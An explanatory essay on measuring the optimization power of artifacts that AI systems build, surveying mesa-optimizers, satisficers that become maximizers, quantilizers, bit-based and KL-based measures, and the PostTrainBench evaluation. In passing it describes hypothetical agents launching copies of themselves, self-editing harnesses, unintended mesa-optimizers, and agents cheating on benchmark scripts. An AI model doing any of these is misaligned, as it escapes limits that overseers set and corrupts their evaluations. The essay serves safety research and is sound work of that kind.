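# How to Measure the Optimization Power of a System That an AI Builds

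## What does it mean for an AI to build an optimizer?

Optimization means moving some state of affairs towards outcomes that rank high on an ordering, such as lower cost, a shorter route or more games won. An optimizer is a system that does this when it runs. Engineers have written optimizers for decades, including route planners, chess programs and the training algorithms of machine learning, and AI systems now write them too. An AI system that designs, writes or trains something is a *builder*, and the runnable thing it produces is an *artifact*. Many artifacts don't optimize anything, and those that do differ enormously in *optimization power*, which is how much higher outcomes rank on the ordering with the system than without it.

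The difference between an optimizer and other software matters to anyone who wants to limit what AI systems make. A company might let its AI write software freely but forbid it to produce a stronger optimizer than the ones the company already runs. Deciding whether a finished artifact breaks this rule requires a definition of an optimizer and a measure of its strength, and researchers have not agreed on either.

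Suppose a firm asks an AI to improve its warehouse schedule, which assigns each truck a dock, a loading time and a crew. The AI could deliver (A) a fixed list of rules that fits on one page. It could deliver (B) a program that runs a tree search over schedules, adding one assignment at a time, predicting the overtime and late deliveries on each branch, and keeping the best. Or it could deliver (C) a language-model agent with tools that let it read the order book, run code, write to the haulage companies and change bookings. All three might cut overtime by the same amount in their first week.

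### Optimized things and optimizing things

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The paper uses a bottle cap to separate the purpose for which somebody optimized a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself optimizes for. A cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would, but the cap itself does not search. An image classifier is similar. Training reduced its error rate, but the finished network does not generally search for anything when it labels a photograph. On this view, two systems with identical behaviour can differ in whether they are optimizers, because that depends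 on the algorithms they run.

The bottle cap example first appeared in Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits Abram Demski with the idea. Filan was arguing against definitions that say a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. Under these definitions, a bottle cap counts as an optimizer because without it the water would spill or evaporate. Filan's liver also counts as an optimizer of his bank balance, though nobody would describe a liver as a device for making money. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and it is hard to imagine any other behaviour of the liver that would make him richer.

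The test can also fail in the other direction. In Filan's later post *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a decent Go player is playing a game while the master Shin Jinseo stands unseen behind him, ready to take over if he falters. Removing the player makes his side more likely to win, even though he was trying to win. The same could easily happen in the warehouse. If a better scheduler takes over whenever program B fails, then switching B off improves the schedule, although B is still a tree search.

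Filan wanted a definition of an optimizer that people could check from the source code, partly so that they wouldn't have to run a dangerous optimizer to find out that it is one. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had produced such a definition.

### Flint's definition

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system by its behaviour. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, called the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way.

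His first example is a few lines of code that find the square root of two. The program starts with the estimate x = 1 and repeatedly moves x a small step downhill on (x² − 2)², which reaches its minimum of zero when x² = 2. If someone overwrites x with a different number while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421, whereas most software would crash or return a wrong answer. The target set contains only 1.41421, the basin contains the many values of x from which the program reaches it, and the overwriting is the disturbance.

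The basin is smaller than Flint says. He counts every number that the computer can represent as a valid starting point, but with his function and step size of 0.001, an estimate that starts at −1 settles on the negative square root of two, and one that starts at 100 diverges. A description of the program's purpose would not reveal this. You would have to work through the arithmetic or try the starting points to find out, and for a large artifact only trying them may be practical.

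The bottle cap fails Flint's definition. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside would not tend to return. Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer. He considers a person earning money in an economy an optimizing system, but thinks asking which organ does the optimizing is a mistake, much like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

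Optimization on this account comes in degrees. A ball dropped anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, so the valley and ball form a weak optimizing system. A wall across the slope would stop the ball, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over the wall. Adding the robot leaves the target unchanged and lets the system withstand many more kinds of disturbance. A commenter on Filan's post made the same point by imagining a super-intelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on against determined opposition, while an ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances.

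When we apply the definition to the warehouse, the system is the running artifact and the warehouse together, and the targets are the small share of schedules with little overtime and few late trucks. If a truck breaks down at noon, rule list A assigns docks as it did before, and the afternoon may go badly. If one of its rules happens to be "give a late truck's dock to the next in line", A can handle that disturbance, so it belongs low on the scale rather than off it. Program B searches again from the new situation. It recovers from every disturbance that its model of the warehouse can represent, and from no others. Agent C might find a replacement truck.

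Flint also asks how easily a tiny change could give a system a different target, which he calls *retargetability*. Changing one line of B, to replace the overtime score with a fuel score, makes the same search serve the new goal. A's whole rule list would need rewriting, because its optimization happened when the builder chose the rules, whereas B optimizes as it runs. The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour that some process selected for its results from behaviour guided by predictions about results, and notes that real cases often mix the two. The builder may have tested a million rule lists to arrive at A, while B may be a textbook algorithm that it wrote in one pass, so A may have taken more search to build even though it does no searching itself.

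A critical review below Flint's essay argues that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer writes that an agent can steer a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas Flint's definition also covers infectious bacteria and runaway global warming. The reviewer adds that a target set only divides outcomes into hits and misses, while a utility function would grade them. Both objections matter for artifacts. B may perform very well in the one warehouse it models while C copes with a warehouse it has never encountered, and measuring robustness within a single basin would not reveal that difference. Flint's definition still has a practical advantage over the one in Hubinger and colleagues, because an evaluator can test whether an artifact meets it by running and disturbing the artifact, without having to find an algorithm inside a trained network.

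### What a builder can produce

The most straightforward kind of artifact is **solver code**, such as program B or the square-root program. A person reading it can see the search as a loop and a scoring function.

**Trained weights** are harder to judge. A neural network is a long list of numbers adjusted by a training algorithm, and the list does not show whether the network searches. As evidence that a network can search, Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built a tree search into it, and to experiments in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms from training alone. They call a learned model that is itself an optimizer a *mesa-optimizer*, and they warn that training could produce one that the programmers never intended. They wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which this happens were very poorly understood.

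An **agent harness** is the control code around a language model, and it changes none of the model's weights. According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), a harness selects the information that reaches the model at every step, sets which tools are available, trims the history of a long conversation and determines when the work is done. Agent C is an existing model plus a harness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that when the same model runs in different harnesses, its typical failures depend on the design of the harness, and the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) it uses per solved task can vary tenfold.

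Builders already rewrite harnesses. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model attempts a set of tasks, a program groups the failures by cause, and the same model proposes small edits to its own harness. Edits that pass validation go into the next version, so the harness changes over time while the weights stay the same. Shah and Kathrotia tabulate more than a dozen such systems, and some of the artifacts in their table are themselves builders. Turbo Harness trains a small model that writes a custom harness patch for each new task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits the code that it uses both to do its tasks and to edit itself. An artifact that carries on the same kind of work as its builder is a *successor*.

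Last, a builder may deliver **a dataset or a training run**. A dataset does nothing by itself, so the artifact to judge is the trained model, whose weights no one wrote. There can then be optimizers at three levels: the AI that designed the training, the training algorithm that adjusted the weights, and possibly the trained model.

### Mild optimization, and why it may not last

One way to keep powerful optimizers safe would be to limit how hard they optimize. *Mild optimization*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates this with a request to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, rather than going on to improve its score in the twentieth decimal place or cover galaxies with pink cars.

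Capping a system's reward does not limit how hard it optimizes. Suppose a system scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra pink cars add nothing to the score, but the system is never completely certain that a car is pink, so it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. It can always use more resources to become slightly more certain.

*Satisficing* does not rule out building a maximizer. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score clears a threshold, say 0.95. It has no reason to prefer 0.9999 to 0.96, but extreme plans also clear the threshold, including "build a maximizer and let it handle the car". In Arbital's terms, satisficing is *reflectively consistent* because its rule allows a satisficer to remain one or build another, but it is not *reflectively stable* because the same rule also allows building a maximizer.

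The argument goes back to *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), which makes a stronger claim. An agent that maximizes a utility function U achieves at least as much expected utility as an otherwise equivalent agent that satisfices U, because the maximizer always takes the better option and the satisficer sometimes does not. So if a self-improving satisficer would need a complicated strategy to reach its threshold directly, but could rewrite itself simply, an easy way to reach the threshold is to become a maximizer and let the maximizer work out the strategy.

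A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she declines. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expectation before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expectation to (8 + 10)/2 = 9 and meet the threshold, so she rewrites herself as one.

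Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold gains nothing by changing, and that an agent with a suitably bounded utility function would not care. Armstrong answered that an agent of the second kind is just a maximizer of the bounded function. The first objection does weaken the word "want" in his title, because in many situations the satisficer is merely indifferent to becoming a maximizer. That indifference is still a problem for anyone relying on the satisficer to act mildly, since it may follow whichever plan it finds first. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) makes roughly this weaker claim. Maximizing always counts as satisficing, but not the reverse. He also considered agents that must keep their expected utility *within* a range. This rules out the pure maximizing policy, but such an agent may still mix an extreme policy with deliberate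 waste so that the average falls within the range.

Jessica Taylor proposed another approach, *quantilizers*, in 2015. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. In the warehouse, a quantilizer with q = 1% might draw a thousand schedules of the sort human planners write, keep the ten best and pick one of those at random. The result should beat an average planner's schedule and still look like something a planner could have written.

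The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests that a quantilizer can avoid building a maximizer. Maximizing is a fine way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize, and a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the base distribution. Arbital agrees that a quantilizer is not "just as happy" to construct a more powerful optimizer. Garrabrant and Demski see less protection, writing in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a quantilizer has "no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds new agents.

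The base distribution limits how much more likely any action can become. The limit is low where building an optimizer is very unusual, but it isn't unusual for an AI whose job is to write scheduling software. Many human engineers given the warehouse task would write a tree search, and the best-scoring submissions would probably contain more tree searches than the average ones.

### Why a limit needs a score

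If a mild AI can build an optimizer that is not mild, the obvious remedy is to limit the strength of what it builds directly. Arbital proposes something close to this, in which an AI that optimizes with mildness θ could build another AI of mildness θ, and the power of any optimizer it creates, on purpose or by accident, would count toward its own measured total. The entry gives no method for measuring that power. It also describes the problem as seemingly hard to exhibit in current machine learning algorithms, but that description is out of date now that AI systems routinely rewrite the agents they run in.

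Sorting artifacts by type would be simpler than scoring them, but it would restrict harmless programs and miss other optimizers. For example, a ban on search programs would block program B, which can only rearrange trucks, along with every harmless route planner. It would still allow a trained network that searches internally. It would also allow agent C, whose harness may contain no search code, even though C could write B in an afternoon.

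Suppose X is the scheduling software the firm already uses. B produces better schedules than X but has no other abilities. C produces slightly worse schedules than X, but it can also renegotiate a delivery slot or hire another haulier. Whether B or C is "stronger than X" depends on which outcomes count, how close each system gets to them, from which starting points, and with how much computing time. An early proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would reduce all this to a single number, which measures in bits how improbable an equally good outcome would have been without an optimizer.

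## Can optimization power be counted in bits?

Yudkowsky set out his measure in *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, two essays from 2008. It needs an ordering of the possible outcomes and a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the optimizer is absent or chooses at random. To score an outcome x, add up the default probabilities of every outcome that ranks at least as high as x, then take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total:

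OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default)

An outcome scores 1 bit if the default does at least as well half the time, 2 bits if it does so a quarter of the time, and about 20 bits if it does so one time in a million. For example, if the default is equally likely to reach any of eight outcomes, the second best scores 2 bits, because the default does at least that well 2/8 of the time. Scores for independent tasks add up, because their probabilities multiply.

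The sum includes the better outcomes because almost any exact outcome is improbable. Any particular string of thirty coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so someone could declare afterward that the string was the goal and credit the coin with 30 bits. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the Dovetail research group, lists this problem of trivial targets among the difficult cases for any definition. Yudkowsky answers that stating a supposed goal should shorten the description of what happens by more than the length of the goal itself. The coin's supposed goal gives no net saving. An evaluator can also avoid the problem by fixing the ordering of outcomes before the artifact runs.

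### The measurement as an experiment

Suppose an engineer builds a robot to tidy a room, and the room can only be tidy or untidy. Without the robot, the chance that the room will be tidy by evening is 1/2048. If the robot leaves the room tidy, it scores 11 bits, because 2048 is 2¹¹. If it leaves the room untidy, it scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as an untidy room. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten therefore averages 9.9 bits.

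The 1/2048 is the probability that the room would become tidy without the robot, so learning more about the robot does not change it. Some critics find it odd to measure a physical process with probabilities, which depend on what somebody knows. A person who understood the robot perfectly would expect a tidy room, so the optimization would seem to vanish. But that person could still put the chance of a tidy room without the robot at 1/2048, and the score would still be 11 bits. Becoming surer that the room would stay messy without the robot raises the score, so a probability of 1/4096 would give 12 bits.

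You can also make the measurement without imagined worlds. You set up the messy room, put the robot in and record what happens, then set up the room the same way and record what happens without the robot.

To score program B, the warehouse scheduler, the evaluator would first choose an ordering of outcomes (such as ranking days with less overtime higher), a starting state, and a time at which to read the result. A simulator would then run many days with B and many without it. For each day with B, the evaluator would find the fraction of days without B that went at least as well, and take minus the logarithm of that fraction. B's score would be the average of these values.

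*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that the ordering doesn't specify when to take the measurement, and the choice can matter a great deal. If Agent C spends the first morning writing to haulage companies, it could score below B at noon and well above B at the end of the week.

### Rank ignores size

Yudkowsky's score uses only the order of the outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The default chance of getting at least 3 is 2/3, so an artifact that always gets 3 scores log₂(3/2) = 0.585 bits. Getting 4 has a default chance of 1/3 and scores 1.585 bits, while getting 0 scores 0 bits. An artifact that gets 0 half the time and 4 the other half averages 0.792 bits, which is higher than the first artifact's score even though its expected utility is 2 rather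 than 3.

An artifact that does nothing also scores higher than the reliable one. It leaves the three outcomes equally likely, so it averages (0 + 0.585 + 1.585)/3 = 0.723 bits. Subtracting 0.723 bits from every score would give the idle artifact a score of zero, but the reliable artifact would then score below zero even though it raises expected utility from 2.33 to 3.

The problem is that averaging bits treats them as if they were utilities. Moving from the worst outcome to the second best adds only 0.585 bits, while moving from the second best to the best adds a full bit, even though the first move raises utility three times as much. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who knows the utilities could rank *plans* by expected utility and measure what fraction of all plans do at least as well. That would put the reliable artifact above the gambler, but it requires a default distribution over plans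 and still doesn't measure how much better one plan is than another.

*How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion, opened with the same worry. Its first post observes that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, and that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find but only a tiny bit better than the human one "is not one to fear". A commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem, not a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. That is true, but a legal limit stated in bits would still treat those hundred bits as a very large breach.

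### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

In 2023 Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that would use utilities and still behave somewhat like a measure of information. Their score would depend on the default distribution, the distribution of outcomes with the system acting, and a utility function. They wrote down six formal requirements:

1. *Continuity.* Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
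2. *Invariance under scaling.* Multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change the score.
3. *Invariance under translation.* Adding the same number to every utility does not change the score.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* If expected utility is the same with the system as without it, the score is zero.
5. *Strict monotonicity.* Of two systems, the one that yields higher expected utility gets the higher score.
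6. *Convex-linearity.* If a coin toss decides which of two systems runs, the score of the combination is the average of their two scores, weighted by the odds of the toss.

The second and third requirements exist because the unit and zero point of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The sixth requires, in effect, that each outcome have its own score and that a system's score be the average of these. Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth requirements and fails the others. It fails continuity because, in the example above, the reliable artifact still scores 0.585 bits when the worst outcome's utility is raised from 0 to 2.999, but drops to zero when that utility reaches 3.

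MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that any score meeting all six requirements is expected utility in other units. The sixth requirement makes the score an average of numbers attached to the outcomes, and those numbers are themselves a utility function. The fifth makes this new function rank every gamble in the same order as the original utility function. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that two such functions can differ only by a change of scale and a shift. The fourth requirement fixes the shift by giving the default a score of zero, which leaves only the unit to be chosen.

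One way to choose the unit is to divide by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. If those are the best and worst outcomes, the reliable artifact scores (3 − 2.33)/4 = 0.17 and the gambler scores −0.08. This ranks them correctly, but it is the same calculation a warehouse manager does when comparing average overtime with and without B.

The paper treats the result as only "moderately strong evidence" against finding an interesting measure of this type, since a unit that depended subtly on the default and the utilities might still be useful. A reader questioned the fourth and fifth requirements, asking why robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it should count as less optimization than a menial job just because it might pay less. The reply granted that a measure of how *difficult* a result is to achieve would also be reasonable, but offered the intuition that only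 useful optimization deserves credit. Someone enforcing a limit on artifacts has reason to prefer the difficulty measure, because an artifact that can bring about very unlikely results is a concern even when those results do little for the goal on which it was tested.

### Garrabrant's measure

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth requirement. His measure starts with disturbance, which is how far a system has moved the world from its default, regardless of any goal. The system's score is the least disturbance that would have been enough to do as well as it did. A system that disturbs the world a lot for little benefit gets credit only for the small disturbance that would have achieved the same benefit.

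The usual measure of disturbance here is KL divergence, which gives the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from one distribution with a code designed for another. If p is the default distribution, pₐ the distribution with the artifact and u the utility function, then for an artifact that raises expected utility

OP = the minimum of D_KL(p ‖ p′) over all p′ whose expected u is at least that of pₐ

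In the three-outcome example, the smallest change that raises expected utility to 3 moves half of the worst outcome's probability to the best outcome. This gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and a divergence of 0.138 bits. An artifact that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, equal in size to the smallest change that would reverse the loss.

| Artifact | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's score (bits) | Garrabrant's score (bits) |
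|---|---|---|---|
| Always gets 3 | 3 | 0.585 | 0.138 |
| Gets 0 or 4 with equal chances | 2 | 0.792 | −0.020 |
| Does nothing | 2.33 | 0.723 | 0 |

Garrabrant's measure meets the first five requirements and puts the three artifacts in the right order. But single outcomes no longer have scores, so an evaluator cannot score each day in the warehouse and average the results. The evaluator must first estimate the whole distribution of days with the artifact.

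The measure also depends on how one defines disturbance. With the formula above, a robot that tidies the room 99% of the time scores about 6.6 bits, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time scores about 10, and one that never fails scores infinity. If p and p′ are swapped in the divergence, the robot that never fails scores 11 bits again. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe KL divergence as one option among others, so anyone setting a limit in these bits would have to specify which version of the measure they mean.

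*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimizing power as a parameter that a theorist sets, rather than a quantity to measure. At zero, every state has its default probability. Raising the parameter shifts probability towards higher-valued states. In an example with four states, the best two are both more probable than under the default when the parameter is 1, but only the best one is when it is 10. The parameter is convenient for proving theorems about extreme optimization. It is less useful for measuring an artifact's optimization power, because doubling all the utilities has the same effect as doubling the parameter, which violates the second requirement.

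### Choosing the default

These scores all depend on the default distribution, which the evaluator has to choose. Yudkowsky's example of an optimized object is a Toyota Corolla. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a car, so the Corolla scores an enormous number of bits against random arrangements, but it might score only one or two against other working cars.

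The warehouse has the same problem. Suppose one random schedule in 2⁴⁰ is as good as B's, human planners match B one day in a thousand, and X, the firm's existing software, matches it one day in four. B then has 40 bits if the default is a random schedule, about 10 if it is the human planners, and 2 if it is X. Each figure is correct for its default, but a rule that forbids artifacts above 20 bits would ban B only under the first.

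People often change the default without noticing. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason why many people saw no progress in AI. Some solutions seem obvious to a human, who then gives a machine no credit for finding them, even if a chimpanzee would never find them. That human is using a competent person as the default, whereas the programmers may be using random guesses.

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) proposes a measure closely related to Yudkowsky's. It computes the fractional increase, when the system acts, in the probability of a set of outcomes that are rare without the system but valid by the standards of the field. For the tidying robot, this "lift" is (1 − 1/2048)/(1/2048) = 2047, and adding one and taking the base-2 logarithm gives 11 bits again. When Chattopadhyay applies the measure to text, the baseline might be a simple model that predicts each word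 from the few before it, a weaker language model, or a fixed way of sampling. A coherent page of prose could be extremely rare under the simple model but quite common under the weaker language model.

Demski argues in *Meaning and Agency* (2023) that it is harder than it sounds to use the natural baseline, which is the world running with the system removed. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You cannot predict any single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive. To measure the friend's optimization power, you compare the result with a drive that takes random turns. You can't get that comparison from your actual beliefs, because you expect to reach the airport whichever way the friend turns. You have to forget that the friend is pursuing a goal but keep everything else you know about the city. Demski suspects that a general procedure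 for doing this would need an "agency detector" to identify where the agent begins and ends. If so, the measure could be used to check a guess about where an agent is, but not to find one.

A commenter replied that people make this comparison easily, for example when they judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the same position. Demski agreed that people can do this but doubted that anyone would find a satisfying mathematical version.

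The objection is much weaker for an artifact than for an agent that somebody hopes to discover in nature, because the evaluator already knows which program the builder delivered and can run the warehouse without it. Agent C is harder to remove, since it may have launched copies of itself or arranged for a haulier to send extra trucks next week. Switching C off on Friday would leave those effects in place, so the comparison run must start from a state saved before C did anything. The evaluator also has to decide whether "without C" means no scheduler at all or the scheduler that C replaced.

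### Counting rare successes

Even with an agreed default, the evaluator has to estimate a probability, which is very small for strong artifacts. The simplest method is to sample from the default and count how often the result is at least as good as the artifact's. For the tidying robot, one sample in 2,048 succeeds on average, and estimating the probability to within about 10% takes around a hundred successes. Each extra bit doubles the number of samples needed. At 40 bits, a single success takes about 2⁴⁰ samples on average, or 1.1 trillion. A simulator that ran a whole warehouse day in a millisecond would need 35 years to produce that many.

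Sampling can put a lower bound on an artifact's optimization power even when no draw succeeds. If a million draws contain no success, the default chance of success is probably below three in a million, which would give the artifact at least 18 bits. The true figure could be 19 or 500, but the bound is enough to show that the artifact exceeds a 15-bit limit. Checking a limit of L bits takes a small multiple of 2^L draws no matter how strong the artifact is, so the number of draws depends on where the regulator sets the limit. Plain sampling can easily check a 15-bit limit, but a 40-bit limit would take too many draws to be feasible.

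Sometimes the evaluator can calculate the small probability instead of waiting for the event. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next, and multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text, even if the model would never produce it in practice. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, use this to measure a component of an AI system by how many fewer bits it takes to specify the correct output when the component is present. They point out that a component that raises the probability of the correct output from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ contributes 90 bits, although both probabilities look like zero in a table of success rates.

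In one experiment, a protein model had to fill in hidden parts of 100 real protein sequences. Specifying the hidden parts took an average of 200.65 bits per sequence with the model alone, and 116.80 bits when the system could also consult a related protein as a template. The template therefore contributed 83.85 bits. Detecting any effect by sampling would have taken an enormous number of attempts.

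This method requires the model's probabilities, which a warehouse does not have. It also measures the chance of one exact output, while Yudkowsky's sum includes every output that is equally good or better, so it gives only an upper limit on his score. Where many outputs would be acceptable, Qin and Zhang let the system try a fixed number of candidates and, if all of them fail, count the bits needed to specify the original in full.

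That penalty can dominate the result. In a second protein experiment, feedback from a checking program raised the success rate from 68% to 98% and cut the average number of bits from 402.99 to 27.58. Nearly all of this 375-bit reduction came from avoiding failures, which added more than 1,000 bits each. By contrast, the logarithm of the ratio between the two success rates is only about half a bit. Qin and Zhang stress that their scores depend on the task, the standard of success and the computing budget, and this example shows how much such choices can matter.

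### Correcting for resources

A commenter on *Optimization* objected to the whole idea because a program that tries every possible schedule will eventually find the best one and get the highest possible score. Yudkowsky's essay corrects for this when measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. "Intelligence, in other words, is efficient optimization," he wrote. By this standard he called evolution stupid. It produced the butterfly, which human engineers cannot yet build, but it needed a global ecosystem and vastly more time than engineers take.

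In the 2012 discussion, a defender of the measure argued that it already accounts for resources because the score depends on the outcome achieved. On this view, an AI that will be destroyed in a year and spends that year on an exhaustive search achieves nothing and scores zero. The critic replied that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then get a different score from ten years of it. The defender accepted this and attached the score to the whole system, including the agent, its code, its hardware and the power available to it. That seems right for testing artifacts, since an evaluator tests a particular program on a particular machine. The evaluator should report the program, the machine and the running time with the score.

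Dividing by resources works badly with a logarithmic scale, though. Suppose a program draws schedules blindly from the default and keeps the best. After a thousand draws it has about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per draw. After a million it has about 20 bits, or 0.00002 per draw. The method looks 500 times less efficient only because it ran for longer. It makes more sense to compare an artifact with blind sampling on the same budget, roughly as *active information*, a measure of search power, does. An artifact that reaches 30 bits in a million draws beats blind sampling by about 10 bits.

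Any single figure also leaves out how the score changes with the budget. Qin and Zhang had a system compress short stories into summaries from which it could rebuild them. It needed 292.1 bits per story when it tried one summary, 175.3 when it tried eight and 127.5 when it tried 64.

### From an outcome to an artifact

When an evaluator has chosen a default, estimated the probability and stated the budget, the resulting score still describes only particular outcomes in a particular setting. The evaluator may learn little from it about the artifact that produced those outcomes.

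One commenter in the 2012 discussion compared subtraction with the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to find true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. A random guess has a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of being the 40-bit number that gives a certain total when added to another number, and the same chance of being the only solution to a formula with 40 variables. Both answers count as 40 bits, but a pocket calculator can do the subtraction, while nobody knows a method that solves large cases of SAT efficiently.

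Physical tasks inflate the score further, because they involve so many particles. Chattopadhyay considers Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by speed. If the demon lowers the entropy of a gas by 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin, a tiny amount, it reliably produces an event whose natural probability is about 10⁻³¹⁴⁶, which is over 10,000 bits. By the same arithmetic, a refrigerator that chills a glass of water from room temperature to 4 °C scores more than 10²³ bits compared with a room that has no refrigerator. No scheduling program will come close to that, so a rule that used this score to restrict strong optimizers would apply to refrigerators first, which nobody would want.

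It can also be unclear which system to credit with the bits. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their optimizing once, Yudkowsky noted, but Deep Blue had to find good moves in every game, so its total grows with the number of games it plays. Similarly, the builder of program B may have put very little effort into an artifact that scores 10 bits every working day for years. A person who builds a car also relies on an economy full of other people's discoveries. One commenter thought he could make some sort of motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but perhaps only a wooden bicycle on a desert island.

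Another objection is that two retargetable systems, identical except for their goals, will score differently if one goal is easy and the other is impossible. MacDermott replied that comparisons across different goals can be unfair, but that a measure can still be useful for comparing systems that pursue the same goal. A retargetable artifact such as agent C could therefore score low on the warehouse task and still score high on another. One remedy is to average scores over many goals, which changes the question to one about generality.

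*Measuring Optimization Power* defines intelligence as efficient optimization *across* domains. In a reply below the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not equate intelligence with "some number of bits of raw optimization power in an arbitrary domain". He expected exact scores to be unobtainable for the vast majority of real problems, and regarded the bit measure as an ideal for more practical methods to approximate. The practical method that AI developers use most is the benchmark, which gives every system the same tasks and counts how many it completes.

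## What does the artifact's benchmark score show?

An evaluator can score an artifact on a benchmark without a default distribution or an estimate of a tiny probability. The clearest example for AI-built artifacts is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026), which gives an agent a small language model to train and grades the agent on the model it returns.

### Grading an agent on the model it trains

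The agent starts with a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Companies turn base models into assistants through *post-training*, which usually means training on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then training with rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). In PostTrainBench the agent has to do this alone. It gets one base model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip for training AI. It gets no starter code or training data.

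The agent can run a script that scores its model on the target benchmark, but it may not train on the test questions, change the script or submit a different model. A second AI system checks the agent's code for cheating. If it finds any, the run receives the untrained base model's score.

There are four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks. The benchmarks test competition mathematics (AIME 2025), school arithmetic (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), writing short Python functions (HumanEval), calling software functions with the right arguments (BFCL), creative writing, and health advice. Each pairing of a model with a benchmark is a separate job, so an agent hands back 28 models.

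In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The base model solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent looked for public training data, wrote a filter to remove HumanEval problems from it, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Nearly six hours later the job timed out, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and reached 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it started a last round on 30,000 examples, and the model it submitted scored 37.3%.

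The seven benchmarks do not count equally. Benchmark i has the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (instructᵢ − baseᵢ)

where instructᵢ is the score of the official instruction-tuned versions of the four models and baseᵢ is the score of the untrained versions. Rank and colleagues then scale the weights to add up to one. On AIME, official post-training raises the average from 1.7% to 29.2%, a small gap that gives AIME a weight of 0.23. On BFCL it raises the average from 1.5% to 85.0%, so BFCL has a weight of only 0.07.

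These weights make the overall score easier to interpret because multiplying an agent's gain on a benchmark by wᵢ gives the share of the gap that the agent closed. Dividing the agent's overall gain by the official models' overall gain therefore gives the unweighted average of those seven shares.

In March 2026 the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5% and the official instruction-tuned models 51.1%, so the agent closed 36% of the gap between them on average ((23.2 − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5)). It closed 89% of the gap in function calling, 61% in graduate-level science and 9% in creative writing.

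The 61% in science is less impressive than it sounds, because the trained models answered 25.5% of the GPQA questions correctly and random guessing would get 25%. The untrained models scored 8.5% because base models often fail to give their answer in the required format. Rank and colleagues therefore expect the climb from 7.5% to around 30% to be relatively easy, since an agent can achieve it by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers.

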